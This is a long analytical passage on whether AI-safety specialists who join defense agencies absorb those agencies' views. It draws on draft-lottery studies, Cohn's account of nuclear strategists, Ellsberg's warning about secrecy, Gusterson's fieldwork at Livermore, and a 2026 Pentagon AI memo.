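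The Danish null results don't rule out a moderate effect of military service. Jakobsen and Serritzlew designed the survey to detect an effect of at least 0.15 standard deviations from losing the lottery. But about 70% of the losers completed their service, and so did about 22% of the winners, who had volunteered. The lottery therefore changed whether a man served in only about 48% of cases. If it affected the men's attitudes only by making them serve, an effect of 0.15 from losing would mean an effect of about 0.31 from serving, which isn't far below the Argentine estimates. Even so, the Danish results on obedience and order point away from a military mindset, so the two countries probably do differ.

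The American draft lotteries of the Vietnam era assigned numbers by birthday. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes*, describe earlier work by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker on 260 people who had been in high school in 1965. Men whose numbers put them at high risk of being drafted expressed more liberal views in 1973, but the difference had subsided when they were interviewed in 1982 and 1997. Much of the difference may have come from the prospect of being sent to Vietnam rather than from experiences in the army.

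Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018), in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, questioned men again between 2014 and 2016 and found no appreciable effect across a wide range of political attitudes. The study's appendices show that about 40% of the men with the riskiest draft lottery numbers had served, compared with 18% of those with the safest, and that the share who called themselves Republicans differed by 0.2 percentage points between the two groups. With only 912 men and a 22-point gap in who served, the survey could easily have missed a ten-point shift among those who served because of the lottery. The researchers' analysis of voter records is much more precise. Among about 2.6 million registered voters, men with drafted and undrafted numbers differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point in how often they registered with either major party, so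 service can't have changed many men's party.

Military service may have changed some white men's views about race. Green and Hyman-Metzger used four decades of a national survey to compare white men from the birth years in which the draft lottery had the most effect on who served. Across 20 questions about race, men whose lottery numbers were called gave answers 0.07 standard deviations more favorable to Black people. The estimated effect on those who served because of the lottery was about 0.43. The difference seemed largest in the late 1970s and then shrank. Serving alongside Black soldiers is a natural explanation, and men who faced a lottery that led to no call-ups showed no effect. But the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes the researchers had planned to test. Women with the same birthdays, who weren't drafted, showed a difference of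 0.04, which must have been chance. Effects on the other subjects the researchers had planned to examine, including the military and national defense, were weak.

Two further studies suggest that simple comparisons can exaggerate the effects of service. *Military Service and Immigrants' Integration* used the Vietnam draft lotteries to test whether military service helps immigrants integrate, and found no evidence that it did. The apparent link between service and integration came largely from which immigrants chose to serve. Jakobsen and Serritzlew also describe research by Bove and colleagues on European men who came of age just before or just after their country ended conscription. Ending conscription raised men's trust in institutions only very slightly, by 0.026 standard deviations.

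Combat may be different. Ertola Navajas and colleagues cite a study of former Israeli soldiers by Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik, who used the health rankings that determine eligibility for combat. Exposure to combat hardened the men's attitudes toward the other side and reduced their support for negotiation. Few AI specialists will see combat, but many of their colleagues at the Pentagon will have seen it.

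Most of these studies give little evidence that military service permanently changes a person's politics, with Argentina the main exception. Some of the more convincing changes concern things people encountered directly during their service, and the people they served with seem to matter. Ertola Navajas and colleagues mention two studies that randomly assigned people to companions within the military. In one, Norwegian male soldiers who worked with women became more egalitarian about gender. In the other, white cadets at the US Air Force Academy were more likely to choose a Black roommate if their assigned first-year roommate had been Black. The office a safety-motivated recruit joins may therefore matter more than the agency.

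### Career officials in Brussels

Most safety-motivated recruits resemble civil servants more than conscripts. The political scientist Liesbet Hooghe studied senior permanent officials of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005). The Commission should be good at shaping its officials' views, because it has a clear mission to promote European integration and they often stay for decades. Hooghe reasoned that if the Commission couldn't do this, other international organizations probably couldn't either.

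Using surveys from 1996 and 2002, Hooghe found that the officials supported European authority fairly strongly, but that their support came more from their national backgrounds than from the Commission. These backgrounds included earlier work in a national ministry, loyalty to a national party and how their own country divided power. A Belgian who grew up with several layers of government, for example, might arrive in Brussels already comfortable with adding another.

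Hooghe's result suggests that people with formed political views can work for years in an institution with a strong outlook and still hold views shaped mostly by their earlier experience. But the surveys covered only people who had reached the top and stayed, so they can't show how many skeptics left early, or whether the Commission tended to promote people who had agreed with it from the start.

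### From conscripts to AI specialists

Most people in the military studies were around 20 when they joined. A safety-motivated recruit may well be 35, with a research record and a settled circle of friends. There is some evidence that younger adults are easier to influence. Ertola Navajas and colleagues cite research by Giuliano and Spilimbergo, who found that recessions affect people's lifelong beliefs more if they live through them between the ages of 18 and 25. Hooghe's study of officials also suggests that older recruits may be harder to change. But Green and Hyman-Metzger think their results fit a theory that adults remain open to new experiences throughout their lives, so being older probably offers only partial protection.

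Specialists face milder pressure than conscripts, but for longer. An AI researcher doesn't live under barracks discipline but might stay for ten years, while most conscripts served for about one. The specialist's work also bears more directly on the opinions in question. An AI specialist at the Pentagon may have to write about Chinese intentions every week, whereas a Danish conscript guarding a depot doesn't have to assess Russia's.

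Conscripts also had no choice about joining, and some probably resented it. In Denmark, men who lost the draft lottery leaned slightly toward a party that wants military service to be voluntary, though this could be chance. Someone who chose to give up a much larger salary to join an agency has a strong motive to believe the work is worthwhile, which could make them easier to persuade than a reluctant conscript.

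AI specialists who could find another job within a month are harder to pressure because they have less need to please a supervisor, but they can also leave more easily. In an office full of them, attrition should account for more of any shift in the average view than it would among conscripts, who can't resign. An outsider who talks only to those who stayed would probably overestimate how much the job changes people.

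The studies also didn't measure how much risk of losing control of an AI system people would accept to stay ahead of a rival country. Support for coups, trust in the police and warmth toward other people are at best loosely related to that. A recruit could keep the same party, personality and feelings about their country and still become more or less willing to accept the risk.

The lottery studies also mostly questioned men long after they had returned to civilian life, while a safety-motivated recruit has the most influence during the job. Suppose an official takes on the agency's outlook for six years and loses it after moving to a university. Fifteen years later, a survey like the Danish one would find nothing unusual about them, even though the agency had acted on their advice for those six years.

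## Do recruits take on the agency's view of the adversary?

The surveys of conscripts asked mostly about politics, trust and personality, and seldom about a particular rival, whereas an AI specialist in a defense agency has to think about one constantly. The specialist works in one office among many and writes about China in the agency's vocabulary, using whichever reports reach that office. Each of these influences could lead the specialist to adopt the agency's view of the threat, even if nobody tries to persuade them.

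### A year among the nuclear strategists

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) is the best-known account of how a security vocabulary can affect a newcomer. In the summer of 1984, Cohn, a feminist and an opponent of US nuclear policy, was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and work out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. She was appalled by how calmly they discussed it, and stayed for a year at the university center that employed some of them to find out how they could think that way. She attended lectures, talked to analysts and interviewed graduate students.

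At first Cohn noticed the euphemisms. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Attacks on cities were called "countervalue", and dead civilians were "collateral damage". Much of the jargon was also sexual, with solemn talk of "deep penetration". But she liked many of the men and thought them unusually decent, so she couldn't attribute all of this language to callousness.

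Then she learned to speak as they did, calling submarine-launched cruise missiles "slick'ems", and enjoyed it. Fluency made her feel in control, and the more she joined in, the less nuclear war frightened her. She thought this was partly because the language describes war from the position of the people who use the weapons. For example, she quotes a general who worries about keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment", a phrase that leaves out the people being burned.

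For a while she asked her questions in ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded, however well informed the questions were. When she switched to "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", she got long and serious answers, but she could no longer say what she had come to say. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons.

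One argument she came across shows what the language left out. It held that if each missile carries one warhead and destroying an enemy silo takes two, whoever strikes first ends up worse off than the victim. If both sides have 1,000 missiles, the attacker can fire them all, destroy 500 and have none left, while the victim still has 500. The missile count is correct, but it ignores the thousand nuclear warheads that have just exploded in the victim's country.

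Cohn also asked why American planners planned around what Soviet forces could do rather than what Soviet leaders intended to do. Analysts replied that nobody can be certain about intentions, so it is prudent to assume the worst. She thought that people who planned for the worst case gradually came to believe in it. Similarly, an analyst who spends a year studying what China could do with an AI model that finds software flaws may become sure that China will do it.

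Within weeks she had stopped noticing the language and "had started to think in it". She could discuss nuclear weapons for days without picturing the people they would kill. Once she got excited about a new military argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and only a day or two later was she aghast that she had acted as if the moral argument weren't enough. Another time she was proud to work out that two competing arms control proposals both assumed a permanent conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, then realized she had known this before she arrived.

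Cohn clearly still opposed the arms race when she wrote the article, but the thoughts that came to her while she was working had changed. In a recruit, such a change could have much the same effect as value drift, even if the recruit's values stayed the same, because the recruit's memos will contain whatever came to mind that week. Cohn could also step back after a day or two because observing her own reactions was part of her research, a reason few officials with a deadline have.

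She thought that reformers have to learn the language before anyone inside will listen to them, but that learning it narrows what they can think, and she saw no way out of this dilemma. She also doubted that fluency gives reformers much influence, because she suspected that officials often use strategic language to justify decisions made for other reasons. Even so, she was glad to have learned the language, and left with questions she couldn't have asked as an outsider.

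### What one observer can show

The political scientist Paul Musgrave teaches Cohn's article with some reservations. In the lecture notes *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, Musgrave points out that the article draws on one person's experience of a small, entirely American part of nuclear life. Musgrave also doubts that the language is what changes newcomers. On this view, they change because they want to belong to a powerful and exclusive group, and their way of speaking follows.

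Cohn's own evidence fits either explanation. The workshop paid its guests a large honorarium, and its lecturers kept mentioning what they had told Kennedy. If the words are the problem, a recruit could guard against it by writing a plain-English version of each memo. This would do little if the problem is the wish to belong, and keeping close friends outside the agency would matter more. Musgrave adds that campaigners against nuclear weapons may have their own in-group jargon. Much the same is true of AI safety, so a recruit may be exchanging one restrictive vocabulary for another.

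Larkin (2025) gives a similar first-person account in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*. Larkin recalls reading Cohn as a student and taking the field's jargon as a challenge. Years later, as a nuclear scholar, Larkin grew impatient with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon, and attributed this impatience to indoctrination. But Larkin had learned from Cohn what to look for, so the two accounts aren't independent. Larkin also leaves open whether sanitized language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

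The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's experience supports Musgrave. Gusterson was an antinuclear activist in San Francisco in the 1980s. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that his opposition first weakened when a weapons scientist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued the other side at a high school event. This impressive opponent influenced him three years before he moved to Livermore to study the scientists and became immersed in their language. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that in two and a half years of fieldwork he found more political variety than he expected, including a surprising number of liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and the Reagan administration's agenda. People can evidently share a workplace, a jargon and a belief that their work is worthwhile without agreeing about politics.

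Interviews with former officials suggest that recruits do face pressure to take on the agency's view, but that it varies between offices. *The "Consensual Straitjacket"* (Hurlburt, Weingarten and colleagues, 2019) reports on conversations with 23 women who had worked at senior levels on nuclear weapons, arms control and nonproliferation. Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, said that newcomers had to "master the orthodoxy" before they could have an opinion. A mentor told Elaine Bunn, another Pentagon official, that nobody there would take her seriously if she worked only on arms control and not on targeting. The women described the deterrence offices as closed and hierarchical, and the arms control offices as more open to new ideas.

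One Pentagon official told the interviewers that she still saw her job as preventing the use of nuclear weapons, and that spending her days thinking about how to use them was draining. Others may simply have kept quiet. *What Four Decades of Women Working in Nuclear Policy Found* (*Ms.*) reports that both men and women held back some of their policy ideas. A recruit to an AI office might have more freedom to speak up, since one interviewee found that people in cybersecurity, also a young field, were much more willing to listen to newcomers than people in the nuclear field.

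### What advisers told presidents

In 1969, the political scientist Graham Allison based a theory on an old Washington saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit". Under this theory, officials urge whatever serves their own agency, so we would expect diplomats to favor talks and Pentagon officials to favor force. If the theory is right, a job at the Defense Department should make almost any recruit more hawkish.

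A study of Cold War crises tested this against private advice to presidents. It covers 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration, when the president and his advisers considered using force abroad. The evidence is 5,404 statements by 176 people, drawn from 382 documents, nearly all once secret. The researcher included only memos to the president and records of meetings he attended.

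The researcher labeled 475 passages by hand as military or political. Military passages dealt with the size, quality and location of the rival's forces. Political ones dealt with its domestic politics, its resolve, or the difficulty of turning a battlefield victory into the result the United States wanted. A computer program then used the words associated with each label to sort the remaining passages. In tests, it matched the hand labels 88% of the time. To measure uncertainty, the researcher counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". The researcher had to read the documents to judge who was more hawkish, because advice to use conventional weapons is dovish if everyone else is proposing nuclear ones.

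State Department advice was about 60% more likely than other agencies' advice to be mainly political, and it contained about 12% more words expressing uncertainty. The 60% gap shrinks when advice is compared within the same crisis, though a finer measure still shows a difference. But the diplomats weren't reliably more dovish. In nearly half the crises, State and the Pentagon's civilians wanted much the same thing. The Pentagon's civilians were more aggressive in 30% of crises and State in 25%, a gap that could easily be chance.

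After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Defense officials compared airstrikes with mining harbors, while State officials discussed how Moscow would react and whether North Korea would respond to diplomacy. The heads of the two departments later switched sides on bombing. That year Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52s against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

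This is good evidence against the simple version of the saying, at least for senior officials in a crisis. Presidents choose these officials and can fire them, which discourages them from pushing their agency's interests. The saying may hold better in quieter times, when the argument is over budgets. The study also only compares agencies with each other. If everyone in the government had taken on the same view of the Soviet Union, State and Defense would have agreed just as often. So the study shows that the Pentagon's civilians weren't clearly more hawkish than the diplomats, but not that officials in general avoided adversary focus.

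It does show that officials in different agencies talk about different things. An AI specialist at the Pentagon will probably hear a lot about Chinese chips, drones and data centers, and less about what Chinese leaders fear, partly because hardware is easier to observe. The specialist could accept all these reports and still have a one-sided view of China, because the missing information is the kind that might make it look less threatening.

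### Twenty signals and eight reports

An example with invented numbers shows how far one-sided evidence can mislead someone who reasons correctly. A recruit thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival country is racing to deploy dangerous military AI. Over a year, the agency picks up 20 separate signals, such as a chip purchase, a speech or a weapons test. Each signal has a 60% chance of looking alarming if the rival is racing and a 40% chance if it isn't. Eight signals turn out to be alarming and twelve reassuring, but the recruit hears only about the eight alarming ones because nobody writes urgent reports about reassuring signals.

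A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. An alarming signal is 1.5 times as likely when the rival is racing as when it isn't (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. Eight of them multiply the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, which brings them to about 11 to 1. The recruit is now 92% sure that the rival is racing.

A colleague who sees all 20 signals also has to count the reassuring ones, each of which multiplies the odds by two thirds (0.4 ÷ 0.6). Eight of these cancel out the eight alarming signals. The other four reduce the odds to 0.43 × (2/3)⁴, or about 0.085, which is a probability of about 8%. A low probability is expected because a rival that isn't racing would produce eight alarming signals out of 20 on average, while one that is racing would produce twelve.

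Every report the recruit read was accurate, and the recruit's values haven't changed. The mistake was to treat eight selected signals as if they were the only ones. Someone who knew about the selection, and that there had been 20 signals, could reach 8% without seeing the other 12. Without the total, they would have to guess. If there had been 16 signals, for example, the good and bad news would cancel out and the answer would still be 30%. Secrecy can make the total hard to find out.

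The same problem can affect the recruit's old friends. If they hear only the twelve reassuring signals, perhaps from Chinese colleagues at conferences, they will put the chance of a race at about 0.3%. A recruit who arrived with that estimate and then saw all the signals would rightly become more worried about the rival.

Agencies have some good reasons to pass on alarming news first, since missing an attack is usually worse than raising a false alarm. That can justify preparing for an unlikely attack, but it doesn't make the attack more likely. An agency can correct for the selection by reporting how many signals it checked as well as how many were worrying, or by assigning someone to collect evidence that the rival is showing restraint. Tracing reports to their origin also helps. If all eight alarming reports repeat one intercepted message, they count as a single signal, and the recruit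 should be only about 39% sure.

Correction is more likely when events soon prove an analyst right or wrong, as with a forecast of next month's missile test. A judgment about what China will do with AI over ten years can't be checked that soon. Leaders can also cut off a source of correction. According to the study of Cold War advisers, President Bush did this before the 2003 invasion of Iraq by sidelining the State Department, which was well placed to judge Iraqi politics. The administration was then surprised by how Iraqis received American troops.

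### Did the recruits bring the race with them?

All of this assumes that recruits start focusing on the adversary after they join. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the AI safety field has been spreading this focus. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of using a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify putting AI into military systems before anyone has shown it to be safe enough.

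Much of Khlaaf and Myers West's case is about engineering standards. Even during the Cold War, when the nuclear arms race was beyond dispute, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed numerical limits on the risk that nuclear power could impose on the public. Starr thought technical experts should measure the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers now do both, and have also borrowed engineers' terms and weakened them. A "safety case" used to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use the term in their policies for vague claims about what a model won't do, with no stated limit on acceptable risk.

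The charge is partly fair. The writing they cite includes a *Wall Street Journal* article on keeping America's AI advantage, co-written by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an article on superintelligence co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Someone who had read a lot of this before taking a Pentagon job would already be used to thinking of AI as a contest with China. An observer might later blame the agency for a view the recruit brought to the job, as with the Horizon fellows and export controls.

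But Khlaaf and Myers West argue from selected examples and didn't survey the field, so they can't show how common the view is. They also tend to treat companies that sell AI and organizations that worry about it as one group. Many people in AI safety talk about a race because they want to stop it, like the hypothetical researcher who hoped for technical talks with China. Later progress in AI has also undercut Khlaaf and Myers West's doubts about what it can do. That progress doesn't weaken their argument about standards, because a very capable system can still be unsafe for a particular military use.

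A recruit who believes that China is a serious competitor with military ambitions may simply be right. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. But that belief doesn't imply that the United States should test its systems less. Khlaaf and Myers West think that hasty deployment would leave American forces with unreliable systems that an enemy could exploit, so even someone who cares only about beating China has a reason to want the systems tested.

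### The Pentagon's current view

Recruits to the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, can read its outlook in a six-page AI strategy memo that the secretary sent to senior leaders on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memo describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and says that "speed wins". The secretary wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and the memo lists testing and evaluation among the areas where leaders should remove "blockers". The secretary also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use" and tells leaders to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

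The memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" will strike safety-motivated recruits most. The memo doesn't define "alignment", and the word could have either of two meanings here. AI researchers use it for whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, but officials also use it for agreement between offices. If the memo uses the researchers' meaning, the department has officially answered the question that many recruits join to work on.

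The memo gives little evidence for that answer. It refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but doesn't name China or describe what any rival is doing, though its classified annexes may. The secretary also expects staff to have "internalized" the new approach, which is the aim of organizational socialization but is rarely stated so openly. Managers will feel this expectation because the department will track how fast its main projects deploy AI and base later funding largely on how much people use the systems and what difference they make. Other parts of the department have taken up the message. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Air Force secretary tells every leader to "dismantle barriers".

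The official view was different in 2023. When the Pentagon released its previous AI strategy that year, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio. A recruit who agreed with Hicks then and agrees with the memo now may have learned something about China in between, or may just have followed the leadership.

The memo's case for speed depends heavily on how likely it is that a rival is racing. Suppose that skipping a set of tests raises the chance of a disastrous accident by two percentage points. If the rival is racing, the time saved lowers the chance of an equally disastrous defeat by five points, and if it isn't, the time saved has no benefit. Skipping the tests is then worthwhile only if the chance of a race is above 40%. The recruit who read eight alarming reports and is 92% sure of a race would agree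 with the secretary, while the colleague who saw all 20 signals would insist on the tests, even though they both care about the same things.

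## What does working in secret do to a person's judgment?

The recruit who read only the eight alarming reports can't easily ask a friend outside the agency what might be missing. The recruit can't describe classified reports, and the friend can't assess a conclusion without knowing the evidence for it.

### What a clearance holder agrees to

New American officials must sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see classified information, using *Standard Form 312* (2013) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The duty to keep the secrets lasts for life, and someone who breaks it can lose their job and go to prison.

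Suppose Ellen, the hypothetical researcher in the defense AI office, comes to believe that China is hiding a dangerous military AI program. Her old research group would have challenged such a claim over lunch. Now she can tell them only that she has become more worried. They can defer to her or discount what she says, but neither helps her find out whether she is wrong.

The agreement still lets signers talk to Congress in the ways the law allows. They can also report lawbreaking, gross waste or a substantial and specific danger to public safety to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct in an agency. These channels could help an official who learns that a unit is about to deploy an AI system that nobody can control, but are little use to one who only wants to know whether they have misread the evidence about China.

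Many clearance holders also have to submit their writing for review before they publish it, and at the CIA they have to do so even after they leave. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, but the delay can matter more than the cuts. AI researchers argue about a new result within days. If Ellen's reply to a critic takes two months to clear, other researchers will have moved on. After this happens a few times, she will probably stop replying and lose the corrections that readers would have sent her.

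The rules on foreign contacts have a similar effect. Clearance holders must report foreign travel and close or continuing ties with foreign citizens. They can still be friends with a researcher in Beijing, but the friendship involves paperwork and perhaps awkward questions. That is why Ellen let hers lapse while she was being vetted. Her Chinese friend was the person most likely to notice if she mistook a boast in a Chinese speech for a plan.

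Cleared colleagues can fill only part of the gap. Agencies divide their secrets into compartments and give officials access only to those their work requires, so the person at the next desk may not be allowed to read the report that changed Ellen's mind. Most of those who can read it do the same work she does and have read the same things.

Keeping an employer's secrets also affects how people feel. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports surveys and experiments with a total of 12,211 people. People keeping secrets for an organization felt more isolated, which was associated with more stress. They also felt that they had higher status, which was associated with finding their work more meaningful. The researchers measured well-being, not changes in opinion. Still, a recruit who feels cut off from old friends and respected by new colleagues has two reasons to listen more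 to those colleagues.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

The best-known description of what secrets do to a newcomer comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In December 1968 he was an analyst at Rand, a research institute that worked for the military, and was advising Henry Kissinger, soon to be President Nixon's national security adviser. On December 27 he also gave Kissinger some personal advice, which he recounts in his memoir *Secrets* (2002).

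Kissinger had handled top secret papers as a consultant. Ellsberg told him that he would now get perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances above that level. The new information would exhilarate him at first, Ellsberg said. Almost as quickly, he would feel like a fool for having criticized presidents' decisions for years without knowing what the presidents knew, and for having known people with this access for a decade without guessing that they had it.

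That would last about two weeks. Then he would get used to the daily intelligence, forget he had ever lacked it, and think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret information leaves out a great deal, is often inaccurate, and can mislead him as badly as the *New York Times* can.

Ellsberg warned Kissinger that he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the clearances. He would keep asking himself as he listened, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg thought this was so torturous that people eventually stop listening, and said he had seen it happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. Kissinger would also have to lie carefully about what he knew, so he would come to think of uncleared people only in terms of what he wanted them to believe. He risked becoming, in Ellsberg's words, "something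 like a moron", unable to learn from most people in the world, even those with far more experience than he had.

Ellsberg compared secrets of this kind to the potion Circe gave shipwrecked sailors in Greek myth. It turned them into swine, who couldn't speak or help one another find the way home. Ellsberg said Kissinger listened soberly.

This is one man's testimony, which he published more than thirty years after the conversation, when he had long been famous for exposing official secrets. The two weeks and the two or three years are his impressions. *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's review of his memoir, admires much of the book but questions his understanding of his relations with other people. His warning has some support from others with clearances. *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* (2015), a TaoSecurity blog post whose author trained as a military intelligence officer and had held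 a clearance since 1991, quotes it with approval. But people who recognize themselves in the warning are more likely to pass it on than people who don't.

Ellsberg's own life only partly fits this. Eight months earlier, at a conference in Princeton, he had heard a follower of Gandhi named Janaki say that she came from a culture with no concept of an enemy. He could hardly understand the remark. He had spent years at Rand, in the Marine Corps and at the Pentagon identifying enemies and predicting what they would do, and thinking without that concept seemed like doing arithmetic without a zero. He asked what she meant, and after two days of conversation he thought her reasoning made sense. So someone with years of high clearances could still learn from someone with none. But he admits that he might have let the remark pass if she had been less beautiful, so an agency can't rely on this kind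 of learning as a safeguard.

Access to secrets also didn't make officials believe in the war. That April, Ellsberg and Morton Halperin, a Pentagon official, went through everyone they could think of in the government and could name only three people who believed in what the United States was doing in Vietnam: President Johnson, his national security adviser and the secretary of state. Some of the others wanted heavier bombing, but Ellsberg thought officials were more willing than the public to withdraw.

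Officials who had the clearances also disagreed with each other, although presidents often didn't hear about it. A president usually asked only the military about military questions, which could keep the CIA's gloomier estimates from him. Ellsberg suggested sending the same questions to every agency, with a deadline too short for them to agree on an answer first. Kissinger liked the idea, and the replies ran to more than 500 pages. The military's optimistic figures implied that the South Vietnamese government would need 8.3 years to win over the people it didn't yet control, while the pessimists' figures implied 13.4 years, if it could be done at all. A recruit who reads one agency's estimate may think it is what the secret evidence shows, unaware that another agency has drawn a different conclusion.

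### Does a "secret" stamp make information look better?

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested whether people think information is better because it is secret. In the first of three experiments, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

The second experiment used two policy papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The researchers explained in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that these were real documents from 1995, since released by the government, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Readers rated the papers higher when the researchers presented them as secret rather than public. The third experiment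 found the same for a single National Security Council document. People also thought a decision was wiser when the information behind it was labeled secret than when the same information was labeled public.

Since the text was the same, the label must have made the difference. People are sometimes right to pay attention to it. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog about intelligence analysis, quotes a passage in which the researchers accept that secret information is sometimes better. A government has more reason to hide an intercepted order than a rumor from a newspaper, so a secret stamp carries some information.

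Suppose Ellen has two estimates of how many advanced chips a Chinese military laboratory owns: 20,000 from a public study and 60,000 from a classified report. If they are equally reliable, her best guess is the average, 40,000. If she gives the second figure three times the weight because it is classified, her guess is 50,000. That would be reasonable if the report's source has seen the laboratory's inventory and is that much more reliable. If the report is only another analyst's guess, no more reliable than the study, her guess is 10,000 chips too high. She can't tell which is true from the classification, and the rules on protecting sources may prevent her from finding out.

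Long experience might change how people react to the label. An analyst who has read thousands of secret reports has seen many bad ones, and may learn to trust secret reports less, as Ellsberg thought people did after two or three years. The experiments don't test this. They are most relevant to someone who has just got access and has little else to judge a report by.

Later experiments on related questions have mixed results, and they don't repeat the original test. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that statements from unnamed officials can increase public support for military action, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people generally dislike secret negotiations, though less so when the talks involve sensitive information. These results are compatible, since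 someone can dislike secrecy as a way of governing and still be impressed by a secret document.

The National Intelligence University (2021) acknowledges that American intelligence agencies themselves also strongly prefer classified to open sources, and that this at times makes their work less accurate. This could be a problem in AI, because researchers in China and elsewhere publish so much. A recruit might know of a public Chinese paper that answers a question better than any intercepted message, but struggle to get colleagues to read it.

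### Behind the fence at Livermore

In 1987 Hugh Gusterson, an antinuclear activist turned anthropologist, moved to Livermore, California, to study people who had worked in secret for years. He had no clearance, so he could enter only the cafeteria of the weapons laboratory. He lived with employees in three houses, went to their churches, played in the laboratory's basketball and baseball leagues, and interviewed dozens of scientists about their lives. He published his book about them, *Nuclear Rites*, in 1996.

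New scientists needed a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets. In a review of Gusterson's book, Yee (1998) notes that it treats getting one as a rite of passage. According to MIT Technology Review, security checks made the scientists proud to belong to a select group, but also led many to police their own behavior and avoid anything suspect, such as meetings of peace activists.

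The scientists couldn't talk about their work at home. One wife found out what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. In a 2008 conversation with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson said that other wives called themselves "science widows" because their husbands were absorbed for months in secret work. Secrecy also made it harder to leave. MIT News reports that scientists who wanted another job might not be able to show an employer all they had done. Another obstacle is psychological. In a later statement reproduced by the National Security Archive, Ellsberg said that people who have spent their lives proving they can keep secrets come to see being trusted with them as part of who they are.

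Nuclear tests turned newcomers into full members of the laboratory, and young designers were apprentices until they got a test of their own. Designers competed to get their ideas onto the test schedule. Those who succeeded might work eighty hours a week as the date approached, and some slept in their offices. A test in the late 1980s could cost $50 million and needed a large team of engineers, chemists and machinists, who became close. The team then went to the Nevada desert and watched the needles on their instruments flicker as the device exploded underground.

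Gusterson also thought that after scientists had overcome huge technical problems to make a bomb work as planned in a test, they found it easier to believe that people can control nuclear weapons and that deterrence works. But a successful test shows only that the bomb explodes, not what a frightened leader will do in a crisis. Someone who watches one AI system after another pass its evaluations could become overconfident in a similar way.

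The scientists' political variety surprised Gusterson, and it suggests that they didn't have to become conservatives to fit in. In a talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he said that most of the scientists he got to know were liberals, though he was giving his impression, not survey results. When he asked why they took the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the advanced equipment, and said little about politics. They thought their work was ethical because nuclear weapons deter war, and they were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. Some considered the work more ethical than making napalm or land mines, which armies do use.

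Gusterson asked the laboratory's scientists whether they had thought about the ethics of their work, and one after another said that they had but their colleagues hadn't. He concluded that many of them did think about it but had no place at the laboratory to do so together. An office can seem unanimous for years because everyone with doubts assumes they are the only one. A safety-motivated recruit might work alongside several people with the same worries and never find out.

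Some of the scientists also didn't know things that anyone could look up. One warhead designer told Gusterson flatly that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't commit the United States to work toward ending the arms race. Gusterson was so angry that he mailed him a photocopy of the treaty.

Brown (1989), a Livermore scientist, gave a more flattering picture in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*. Brown wrote that weapons scientists constantly questioned and debated policy, and that the protesters at the gates made them think harder about ethics, which reinforced their convictions. Brown also gave examples of the laboratory contradicting the government. For instance, while the laboratory was developing the warhead for the MX missile, its analysts told a presidential commission that every suggested way of basing the missile was flawed.

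In another case, the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union was probably violating a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Livermore's experts concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, though a few might have exceeded it. In 1983 Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons design program, and his deputy told a reporter that the evidence didn't prove a violation. Woodruff said that the secretary of energy then woke him with a 5:30 a.m. call to ask how he dared oppose the administration. Woodruff replied that he worked for the University of California, which managed the laboratory, and the secretary apologized.

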